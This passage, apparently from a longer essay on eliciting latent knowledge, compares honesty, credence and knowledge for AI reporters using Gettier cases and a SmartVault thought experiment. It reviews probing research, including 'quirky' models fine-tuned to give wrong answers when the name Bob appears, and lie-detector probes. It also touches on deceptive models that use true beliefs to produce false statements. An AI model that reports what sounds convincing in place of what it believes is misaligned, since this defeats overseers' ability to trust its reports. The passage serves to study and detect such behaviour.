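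The birthday is an awkward case for Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty. Suppose a model gives one date a probability of 0.01 and spreads the rest evenly over all the others. Naming that date is honest by their definition, though it is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues would call it a hallucination and want the model to say "I don't know". (Three different dates can't all be the single most probable one, so DeepSeek-V3 was probably not giving its best guess each time either.)

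If this argument is right, a model may answer confidently even though its internal state shows that it is guessing, and a reporter could recover that uncertainty. But the argument assumes that the model contains some *p* to recover.

### Whether the numbers report a credence

Keeling and Street doubt that we can assume this. They think researchers who attribute confidence to a model mean it literally, as a claim about a state of the model that helps explain what it does. They find it plausible that such states exist, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that any of the three measures reliably detects credences, even if models have them.

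One objection to stated confidence is that each report is a random draw. A model that writes "95%" might have written "80%" on another try. Researchers can avoid this by averaging all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* does this with the first digit after the decimal point. If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.7 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.3, its confidence is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.83. This removes the randomness, but it doesn't show that the average reflects a credence.

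Keeling and Street worry that when credence is estimated from repeated samples, the researcher's settings determine the result. They suggest sampling from the model's full distribution at a temperature of 1, since this matches how the model was trained. They still lack a reason why a model's answers should vary in proportion to its credence.

They think treating the probability of "True" as a credence has a deeper problem, because that probability is assigned to a token rather than a claim. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways of saying "yes" doesn't solve this. The model might also give 0.12 to "probably", which itself expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine that with 0.70 for "yes". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

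On a behaviourist view, which Keeling and Street trace to the statistician Leonard Savage, credences are numbers we work out from an agent's choices. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, it acts as if it were maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. On this view, any number that guides behaviour and obeys the rules of probability is a credence, whatever happens inside the agent. Keeling and Street argue that researchers don't mean credence in this sense, because the researchers' evidence is reports and answer frequencies, and a number worked out from choices wouldn't explain how the model works.

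Researchers have since begun to study models' choices as well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, calibrated that probability, and separately asked the model to rate its confidence in words. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, declined 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to answer as to decline. Confidence predicted its choices about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question or any other factor they tested.

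They also changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, by adding a pattern that distinguished confident cases from unconfident ones. The model then declined to answer between 7.0% and 66.5% of the questions, depending on the direction and strength of the change. However, they had chosen the confident cases by how far the model preferred its best answer to declining, so the pattern might partly represent a readiness to answer, regardless of what the model takes to be true.

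Choices alone don't determine a credence either. Researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold. When the threshold was about 46% and its token probabilities put its confidence at 80%, it answered only half the time. It might have been less sure than its token probabilities suggested, or have treated mistakes as worse than the instructions implied. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to vary what the model gains and loses, and check whether one set of probabilities explains all its choices.

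There is less evidence that models obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives 0.75 to a claim and 0.45 to its negation. If it pays 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 45 cents for one worth $1 if the claim is false, it spends $1.20 and gets back only $1 either way. Kim and Kang's finding about plausible wrong answers suggests that models may make mistakes like this, since rival answers can't both have a high probability. Damani and colleagues found that their training made a model less likely to give high confidence to contradictory answers, but didn't eliminate the problem. People break these rules too, and we still say that they are more or less sure of things. A behaviourist can therefore accept some inconsistency, but not a number that depends mainly on how the question is worded.

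### Reading out a number or making one up

A reporter can only pass on a credence that exists before anyone asks for it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence reports a credence it had already formed, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a question and its own answer, followed by a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. A language model of this kind processes each token using only the tokens before it, so what it computes at the line break can't depend on the later request.

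In one experiment, researchers took the activations at the line break from a question where the model had low confidence and put them into a question where it had high confidence. The stated confidence fell, though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions didn't have this effect.

In another experiment, the researchers prevented the model from looking back at certain tokens as it wrote its rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break changed about 21%. The model seems to evaluate its answer as soon as it has written it, store the result and retrieve it when asked. However, most ratings didn't change, and with a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference. The researchers think the information can then travel through the extra tokens instead,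 and they don't claim that storing and retrieving an evaluation is the only mechanism.

If a model has already evaluated its answer before being asked how sure it is, it might have stored how convincing the answer looks, which a human simulator would also need, rather than a credence. Even if it stores a credence, the number it states may not reflect that credence well. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the activation pattern for stated confidence is separate from the one that tracks whether answers are right.

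A stronger test would change the stored state and check several things that should depend on it. If the state is a credence, lowering it should lower the stated percentage and raise the model's confidence in the opposite claim to match. It should also make the model decline more questions and stake less on its answer, even when nobody asks for a number. If the model makes up a number only when asked, an experimenter should be able to change the percentage without changing those choices.

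In the experiments on declining to answer, stated confidence and token confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, yet each helped predict what the models did. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both numbers partly reflect a richer internal state. If so, a reporter would do better to read that state than to repeat either number, but researchers would first have to work out how to convert it into a probability.

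## A stopped clock and beliefs that are true by luck

Suppose a predictor is almost certain of a true claim, and the reporter states the predictor's credence accurately. The predictor may still be right only by luck, in which case most philosophers would deny that it *knew* the claim. A reporter limited to knowledge would have to leave such beliefs out.

### Ten coins and a stopped clock

In the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. The justification requirement excludes guesses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William flips a coin and confidently believes, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he didn't know that it would.

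Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that a belief can meet all three conditions and still be true by another kind of luck. He assumed that people can have good reasons to believe something false. He also assumed that if someone has good reasons for a belief and correctly deduces something from it, they have good reasons to believe the conclusion too.

In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know either fact. His conclusion is true and he has good evidence for it, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, not the ones he counted.

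*The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a simpler case that Bertrand Russell published in 1948. Someone looks at a clock that shows noon, and it is noon. Unknown to her, the clock broke exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reasons for it, but she would also have believed it was noon if she had looked at five past.

The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that banning inferences from false beliefs would not repair the analysis. The ban would rule out Smith's case, because he reasons from a false belief about who will get the job, but it would not rule out a case that involves no reasoning. James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot that looks exactly like a dog, but a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away.

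Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that adding further conditions won't help unless they guarantee truth. Her recipe starts with a justified belief that meets the new condition but is false, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, philosophers still don't agree that any repair has worked. A designer who wanted a reporter to state only what it knows would therefore have no accepted definition of knowledge to train it on.

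### The frozen sensor

A case like the stopped clock can arise in the SmartVault. The camera is away for repair, so the predictor relies on a pressure sensor under the pedestal, which has been right on thousands of nights. At one o'clock the sensor freezes on "diamond present". At two a thief takes the diamond, and at three an accomplice puts it back. Five minutes later the owner asks whether the diamond is in the room.

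The reporter honestly answers "yes". The predictor believes this answer on good grounds, and it is true. At half past two, the same answer would have been just as well supported but false. The accomplice made the answer true without changing anything in the predictor, much as in Zagzebski's recipe.

A reporter aiming at the truth or at the best guess should say "yes" here, and one aiming at credence should give a number close to 1. A reporter limited to knowledge should stay silent here, but it should say "yes" on an ordinary night, when the sensor works and nobody has touched the diamond. The predictor receives the same readings on both nights, so a reporter that uses only the question and the predictor's state must respond the same way on both and will get one of them wrong. The same argument ruled out a reporter that always tells the truth about the hidden theft, but here the true answer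 is the same on both nights.

The state may reveal some of what knowledge requires. The reporter can read the belief from it, and can also read the justification if "internalist" philosophers are right that justification depends only on what goes on inside the believer. Others hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, and to judge that, the reporter would also need to know about the sensor. On either view, the reporter can't tell from the state whether the belief is true, or whether it is true by luck.

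A real sensor's readings might reveal that it has frozen. They normally drift a little with the temperature, for instance, so a reading that stays identical to the last decimal place is suspicious. A skilled predictor would then become less confident, like Friedl and colleagues' weather agent with its jammed wind gauge, and an honest report would show the change. The difficult cases are those where the freeze can't be detected.

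### Sensitivity and safety

Many philosophers have tried to explain why the stopped-clock belief is not knowledge by asking what the person would have believed if things had been different. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a belief is knowledge only if it is sensitive, meaning that if the claim were false and the person used the same method, they would not believe it. The belief that it is noon fails this test because the stopped clock would show noon at any other time too.

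Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard prefer a condition called safety. A belief is safe if it is true in all similar situations in which the person forms it in the same way. The belief about noon is also unsafe, since she might easily have looked at the clock a few minutes earlier, when it would have been false.

The two conditions can give different verdicts on a frozen sensor:

| Night | Sensitive? | Safe? |
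|---|---|---|
| Sensor works, diamond untouched | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor frozen, diamond stolen and returned | No | No |
| Sensor frozen, but no thief could get near the vault | No | Yes |

On the last of these nights, the predictor would not have detected a theft, but there was no danger of one. Whether the predictor knew the diamond was there is debatable.

Most philosophers now reject sensitivity, because it allows someone to know a claim without knowing what obviously follows from it. Suppose the sensor works, but a fake of the right weight would fool it. If the diamond were missing, the most likely cause would be an ordinary theft, which the sensor would detect, so the belief "the diamond is on the pedestal" is sensitive. The belief "nobody has swapped it for a perfect fake" isn't, because the predictor would hold it even after a swap. A reporter limited to sensitive beliefs would report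 that the diamond is there, but not that nobody has swapped it for a fake. This is awkward for a theory of knowledge, but the owner might welcome it, because the omission points to a gap in her sensors.

Safety has the opposite problem, in that nobody can say exactly which situations are similar enough to count. Williamson and Sosa allow no false beliefs in any close situation, while Pritchard allows a few in the less close ones. Williamson also thinks we partly decide whether a situation is close by asking whether the person knows, so his version can't serve as an independent test of knowledge.

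A high credence doesn't make a belief safe, because closeness is different from probability. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026), a paper on risk management, draws on Pritchard to explain that an improbable event can still be close if a small change would bring it about. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but it would if the balls bounced slightly differently. In the vault, a theft might require four unlikely failures at once or just one loose wire, and the predictor could give the two cases the same probability.

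### Testing a belief by changing the world

The reporter can't tell the lucky night from the ordinary one, but the owner can with an experiment. She has a guard lift the diamond off the pedestal while she watches the predictor's credence. The credence drops if the sensor works, but if the sensor has frozen, the credence stays the same and she learns that the belief was insensitive.

A guard who lifts the diamond has already found out whether it is there, so the test is more useful for later answers, because a sensor that responds tonight will probably respond tomorrow. For a plan that nobody has carried out, the owner could build a replica of the vault and stage the theft there.

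Researchers who have access only to the model can do less. They can change the sensor's input from "present" to "absent" and check whether the predictor's belief changes. It would change on both the lucky night and the ordinary one, because it depends on the reading in both cases. On the lucky night, the link from the diamond to the reading is broken, and no experiment on the model alone would reveal that.

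To test safety, the owner could run the replica through many variations, such as freezing the sensor at different times or sending thieves by different routes, and count how often the predictor wrongly believes that the diamond is present. The result depends on which variations she includes. Even an ordinary night may look unsafe if she includes every night on which the sensor might have frozen, but if she includes only nights with a working sensor, she assumes away what she wanted to test. Philosophers call this the generality problem because it arises from how broadly one describes the method behind a belief.

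Safety is even harder to apply to questions about the future, such as those the owner asks before approving a plan. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, someone read in a newspaper in 2009 that London would host the 2012 Olympics. London did host them, but the British economy could have collapsed first, and in 2009 such a future may have counted as close. If so, a strict safety condition implies that the reader didn't know London would host. A reporter that applied this condition to the vault might never say that a plan will work.

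Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, adapt these ideas to advice from language models when nobody can check whether the advice is right. They ask a model to choose between two options and then see whether its choice survives four kinds of test:

- repeating the same prompt
- changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the options
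- making the situation more specific
- moving to a broader or related situation

A choice that fails either of the first two tests gets "no warrant", and one that passes all four gets "strong warrant". In a trial with 40 decisions that experts had sorted in advance, the average grade never fell from one expert category to the next higher one, for any of the six models. On another 100 decisions, people tended to agree with one another more about choices that received higher grades.

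These tests change the prompt but not the world, so they measure how stable an answer is. Stability is reasonable to want from advice, but a stopped clock is stable too. A predictor that answered "present" under every variation would do well on such a test, but sensitivity requires the answer to change when the diamond is removed. Vardi and Sedoc don't claim that a high grade shows an answer is correct.

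### Five definitions for language models

*Defining Knowledge* (2024) turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on a language model. The simplest definition is true belief. A model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. The comparison is needed because models give fairly high probabilities to almost any grammatical sentence. Following the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, the definition also requires the belief to fit with related ones, because nobody can believe a claim in isolation.

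The paper also lists justified true belief, which it credits to Nozick, although he is better known for sensitivity. Of the remaining three definitions, Williamson's treats knowledge as a basic state with no simpler parts, Zagzebski's treats it as true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, and the third treats it as something that shows in accurate predictions. The last two columns below apply the definitions to the frozen sensor and to the practical problem of testing a model.

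| Knowledge as | Excludes the frozen sensor? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | No | Yes, where someone has the right answers |
| Justified true belief | No | Partly, because a model can give reasons that aren't its real ones |
| A basic state | Yes | No, because nobody can say what to look for in a network |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | Probably | Hardly, because it depends on why the model holds the belief |
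| Accurate prediction | Only if the predictions cover enough | Yes, by testing the predictions |

The predictive definition comes closest to offering both. On the lucky night, the predictor correctly forecasts that the owner will find the diamond if she opens the vault. But it would get wrong what a second scale under the pedestal had recorded at half past two. A tester who asked enough questions like this would find the fault. However, the tester would need the second scale's records, and the predictor could have avoided the mistake if it had been given them.

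*Defining Knowledge* also reports a survey of 105 philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions of knowledge they prefer and whether language models can know anything. Their preferences are evidence about how the two professions use the word, but an owner can't use them to work out which of her predictor's beliefs she needs to hear.

In everyday speech, people often count a true belief as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of asking whether Eugene knows about his surprise party. If he believes that there will be one, the answer is "yes", whatever his reasons. When people say that a predictor "knows" about a theft, they may mean only that it has a true belief about the theft.

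### Should a reporter assert only what it knows?

The best-known argument for holding a reporter to a higher standard comes from Williamson. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he proposed the rule that one should assert something only if one knows it. The rule explains why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, and why it sounds odd to say "The diamond is in the room, but I don't know that it is." It also explains why we shouldn't tell someone that her lottery ticket has lost when our only evidence is the odds.

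But the rule applies to whoever makes the assertion. If the reporter says "The predictor believes that the diamond is in the room", the reporter only has to know what the predictor believes. A good reporter could know that on both the lucky night and the ordinary one. So an owner can accept Williamson's rule and still ask for beliefs, as long as she treats the answers as reports about the predictor.

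A more practical argument for knowledge is that lucky beliefs fail when conditions change. Suppose someone tests the predictor on 1,000 nights without a theft, and the sensor is frozen on 100 of them. The predictor answers "present" every night and is always right. If thieves then take the diamond on 100 other nights, and the sensor is frozen just as often, the predictor will miss about ten thefts. A test that scores only truth gives the predictor full marks even on the nights when the sensor was frozen, and training on those scores would not discourage it from relying on a frozen sensor.

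This is a good reason to find out what a belief rests on, but a weaker reason to withhold it, because the owner may need to hear even a poorly grounded one. Suppose the predictor gives a 0.2 chance that someone is tampering with the vault, based on a flicker in the power supply that has been weak evidence of tampering in the past. This isn't knowledge, since 0.2 is too low for belief, the grounds are poor, and there may be no tampering, so a reporter limited to knowledge would not mention it.

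With the same costs as before, the owner should raise the alarm at any risk above 1/101. Even if she thinks the predictor greatly overestimates the risk and cuts its figure to 0.02, she should still raise the alarm. Letting the reporter state *probabilities* it knows wouldn't solve the problem either, because a poorly grounded 0.2 is hardly a known probability.

In one disputed kind of case, knowledge would give the owner more than belief. Colin Radford described a man called Albert who takes a history quiz, thinks he is guessing, and correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He gets most of the other questions right too, so Radford concluded that Albert had learned these facts and knew them without believing them. A reporter that passed on only confident beliefs would leave out Albert's answer, but one that gave his best guess would include it, so the owner doesn't need to ask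 for knowledge.

She also can't get a reporter of knowledge just by telling a language model to say only what it knows. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested how models of GPT-4's generation handle words such as "know" and "believe". They verified claims most accurately, at 92.1%, when a speaker introduced them with "I know", possibly because they treated the word as a sign that the claim was true. When the claim was false, they tended not to reject it for that reason, which suggests that they didn't firmly grasp that only truths can be known. Later models may understand the word better, but that wouldn't help them detect that a sensor had frozen.

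### Reporting a belief with its grounds

Instead of withholding a doubtful belief, the reporter could state it and add what it rests on. For example, suppose that without the sensor the predictor would give a 0.8 chance that the diamond is in the room, because a known thief is in town. It also thinks that the sensor has a 0.01 chance of being frozen on "present", whether or not there is a theft, and is otherwise always right. The sensor now reads "present", which could have come about in two ways:

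- diamond in the room: 0.8
- diamond gone, sensor frozen: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002

The probability that the diamond is in the room is therefore 0.8 / 0.802, or about 0.998. If the sensor turned out to be frozen, its reading would provide no evidence and the probability would go back to 0.8.

A reporter that states only the credence gives the owner 0.998. The risk of theft is then about 0.0025, well below her threshold of 1/101. A reporter that also gives the grounds could output "0.998, mainly because of the pedestal sensor, and 0.8 without it". Without the sensor, the risk is 0.2, far above the threshold, so she can see that her decision depends on the sensor and send someone to press on it.

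The reporter would give the same report on the lucky night and the ordinary one, and it would be honest both times. She couldn't tell from the report which night it was, but she would know what to check. Likewise, if she hears that the 0.2 suspicion of tampering comes from a flicker in the power supply, she can look at the power supply.

This only works if the stated grounds are the real ones, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave language models various kinds of evidence and measured their confidence. The models were confident and accurate when the evidence was true and relevant, but their responses were inconsistent when it conflicted. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident, though it should have made no difference. So a model's confidence can depend on material it would have no good reason to cite.

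*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses cases in which an AI system acts correctly but explains its action incorrectly, and compares them to Gettier cases. The comparison may be hasty, because a system that misstates its reasons might still have had good ones, just as a surgeon can make the right cut and be bad at explaining why.

A reporter may also receive grounds for a belief without a record of where they came from. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that common designs for AI agents blur the difference between what a system has observed and what it has generated, and calls this a form of the Gettier problem. For instance, the SmartVault might query a second language model about whether the sensor is working. If that model guesses "yes" and the SmartVault stores the reply with its instrument readings, the reporter may later cite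 the guess as a measurement.

The owner can check some stated grounds by removing them. If the reporter reports that the predictor would give 0.8 without the sensor, she can blank out the sensor's input and see whether the credence falls to 0.8. This would catch a reporter that gives whatever reasons a person would find convincing. For example, if it cited the sensor when the predictor had relied on vibrations in the floor, blanking the sensor would change the credence very little.

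It is harder to remove grounds that don't come from any single input, such as a theory the predictor has formed about how thieves behave. A researcher would first have to find that theory in the network and work out what it was about, which is as hard as finding the predictor's belief about the diamond.

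## Models trained to give wrong answers, and experiments that score belief by truth

Researchers usually look for a belief inside a network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as "true" or "false" from the model's activations. Nobody has a list of what a language model believes, so most experiments have scored the probe against the right answers instead.

### A probe fitted to consistency

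Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge" without telling the probe which answers were right. They relied on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and recorded the activations for each. The activations differ partly because only one answer is true and partly because the last word changes. To remove the effect of the word, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text's activation, and did the same for "No".

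The probe gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

- consistency: (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²
- confidence: the square of whichever is smaller, *p*⁺ or *p*⁻

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency penalty is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would be perfectly consistent, but its confidence penalty would be 0.25. Burns and colleagues answer the question by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives 0.85 for "yes".

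The confidence penalty makes the probe poorly suited to measuring credences. If a model had a credence of 0.7 in "yes", a probe that output 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no" would receive a penalty of 0.09, while one that output 1 and 0 would receive none. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities as future work.

The penalties also stay the same if the probe swaps true and false. Burns and colleagues therefore tried both assignments on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, though they also describe a way to choose between them without labels.

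Across ten sets of questions and five models, Burns and colleagues' probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. They left a sixth model out of the average because it had trained on most of the questions. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prompt may have confused the model just by being unusual. The test therefore doesn't establish that the wrong answers misled the model in what it said but not in what it believed.

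They describe their aim in two ways, as finding what a model believes and as answering every question correctly. Accuracy only measures the second.

### Alice and Bob

It would help to have a model that gives wrong answers although it has the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight open models on each of twelve sets of yes-no questions. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contains "Bob". For example, in the addition problems with "Bob", the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 27 + 44 = 71 and accepts 27 + 44 = 81. When a "Bob" prompt asks whether a city is a regional capital, the model answers according to whether it is the largest city in the region.

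Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice, then applied them to prompts with Bob. The right answer and the model's answer are the same in Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to read either. The two answers differ in Bob's prompts, much as the direct translator and the human simulator differ once a theft is hidden. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes gave Bob's.

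The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, which Mallen and colleagues measured by AUROC, here the probability that a true statement gets a higher score than a false one. The floor was a probe trained to give Bob's answers, with an average AUROC of 0.53, and the ceiling was one trained on Alice's, with 0.89. Recovering 89% of the gap therefore means an AUROC of about 0.53 + 0.89 × 0.36 = 0.85, not 89% of questions answered correctly. When the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79.

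They also tried to detect untruthful answers without extracting the right answer. They recorded the usual outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), a follow-up, points out that every normal example in the original data has the name "Alice" and every quirky one has "Bob". A detector could therefore score well by responding to the name rather than to false answers. The follow-up also uses characters who only resemble Alice or Bob.

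The method of Burns and colleagues recovered 54% of the gap on the hard questions, less than probes trained on right answers did. It recovered only 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, even though its supposed advantage is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer.

### What a match with the truth can measure

Both experiments count a probe as successful when it gives the right answer. This measures how well the probe reads the model's beliefs only if the model believes the right answer.

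Suppose a model has beliefs about 100 yes-no questions, and 80 of these beliefs are true. A probe that read every belief perfectly would score 80%. A probe that scored 90% would have to differ from the model's beliefs on at least ten questions, so it would report those beliefs less accurately even though it gave more correct answers. A third probe could get the same 80% as the perfect one but make its 20 mistakes on questions where the model is right. It would then agree with the model on only 60 questions.

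For the same reason, when Burns and colleagues' probe gives a wrong answer, their experiment can't show whether the probe misread the model or correctly read the model's mistake. They acknowledge that their method needs a model that can judge whether a statement is true and does so as it reads.

Mallen and colleagues have better evidence, because the same model answers correctly for Alice. But their ceiling of 0.87 on hard questions shows that the model often lacks the right answer even then. They openly aim at truth, describing ELK as a search for patterns in a network's activations that track the true state of the world. They value a probe if its errors differ from those of the model and of human experts. An owner would value such a probe too, but tracking the truth is different from reporting what the model believes.

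### Properties that coincide with truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the method of Burns and colleagues and that of Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on statements labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, adding negations reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had not learned to detect truth. They may have detected, for instance, whether the words in a sentence usually go together.

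The probe of Burns and colleagues also proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated sentences. They argue that its training was unlikely to pick out beliefs anyway, because many other properties are just as consistent. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they disbelieve its negation, so a probe that detected what most Westerners believe could have no training penalty. The same goes for a probe that detected whether a statement is true and easy to verify online, at least on questions where everything true is easy to verify.

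*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a related weakness. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their final word. The probe then tends to find the next most prominent difference, which may not be knowledge.

None of this shows that language models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject some sceptics' argument that a model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next token. They reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we still keep track of what is true, at least some of the time, because it helps us reproduce.

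### Four standards for a belief

If a high score isn't enough to distinguish a belief from the other things a probe could detect, we need other criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

The first is accuracy, which may seem odd because beliefs can be false. Their main reason for including it is that beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs so well, and mostly false beliefs can't do that. They also considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead, which they found more attractive philosophically because whoever controls a model's training data could deceive it into believing almost anything. But it is hard to work out which falsehoods a model *should* believe after training on most of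 the internet, and much easier to check whether a claim like "Paris is in France" is true.

Herrmann and Levinstein also compare the standard to the task of Davidson's radical interpreter, who can connect the words of an unknown language with the world only by assuming that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. The standard requires accuracy only on settled questions whose answers the model has had ample chance to learn. They present this requirement as a starting point. Once a method works on those questions, researchers can use it to look for false beliefs.

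The suspicious referee shows why the choice of test questions matters. He makes the wrong offside call 40% of the time, so a researcher who tested candidate representations on offside calls might reject the one that encodes his beliefs. If she tested them on how many players were on the pitch or who had the ball, she would probably find it, and could then use it to read his mistaken opinions about offside. Herrmann and Levinstein add that reasonableness could be a better standard than accuracy for a model trained on specially made data, since such training might leave it with very inaccurate beliefs.

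Coherence requires the representation to obey logic and probability, and to give the same result when only the wording changes, as with "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It also requires that a method that reads beliefs about Paris and about Proust work on a sentence about both. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't give a high probability to both "even" and "odd".

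Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model works for every subject. ELK depends on this because researchers can only check a probe on questions with known answers, while the owner needs it for questions whose answers aren't known. The evidence so far is discouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones can differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities.

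The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain. If researchers alter its apparent belief that umbrellas keep people dry, and it then recommends a newspaper, they have evidence that it was using that belief. More complicated behaviour is harder to interpret, because a deceptive model also needs true beliefs but uses them to produce false statements.

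Mallen and colleagues ran a test of this kind by mirroring a model's activations along the direction each probe had found and observing how its answers changed. Mirroring changed the answers far more when the direction was computed from the difference between the average "true" and average "false" activations than when it was found by logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes were best at recovering the truth. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network may not process altered activations properly. Another possible explanation is that the model hardly used what the probes had found.

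### Whose belief has the probe found?

Even a representation that meets all four standards fairly well may not be the model's own belief. The SmartVault's predictor has to forecast what a guard will do, so it may keep track of what the guard believes. Since the guard is right on most nights, a representation of his beliefs would on those nights be accurate, coherent and the same across subjects, and the predictor would use it. A probe trained on those nights could learn to read this representation and classify the diamond as safe whenever the guard thinks it is.

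How the predictor uses the representation might reveal the mistake. If researchers changed the representation from "diamond safe" to "diamond gone", the predictor should forecast that the guard will raise the alarm, but should still forecast that the next inspection will find the diamond. If the representation were the predictor's own belief, both forecasts should change. But to run this test, researchers would need to know the network well enough to tell which forecasts should depend on which belief.

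A model might also not store its belief in a single place. If it combines the outputs of several specialised parts, a probe could learn to read the part that usually agrees with the final result instead of the result itself. Other beliefs may not be stored at all and would have to be inferred, as film viewers infer how much time has passed between two scenes. A reporter that makes such inferences about the predictor could go too far and guess what it could have read from the predictor directly.

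Quirky models raise the same difficulty, because it is unclear whether their wrong answers are lies. The name "Bob" might make a model conceal what it believes, imitate someone who believes something else, or switch to a different rule. In four of the twelve question sets, the question is whether *Bob thinks* that, for example, a city is a capital or someone wrote a book. If Bob is a person who always picks the largest city, "yes" may be a correct answer about him even when that city is not the capital.

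Before running their experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered several ways a model could represent Alice's and Bob's knowledge. It might represent each character's view only when that character is present, in which case there would be no right answer to extract from Bob's prompts. It might represent both views all the time. Or it might always represent the truth, or the view of some typical character, and adjust its output to fit the prompt. They found strong evidence that the model still represents something close to Alice's view in Bob's prompts. This helps anyone who wants to extract the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model itself believes Alice's view.

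von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested how probes cope with a character who sincerely believes falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters and applied eight existing lie-detection probes. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to compare right and wrong answers given under the same character's prompt. The result suggests that these probes had learned to detect things that normally accompany truth, and that role-play had separated the two.

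### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

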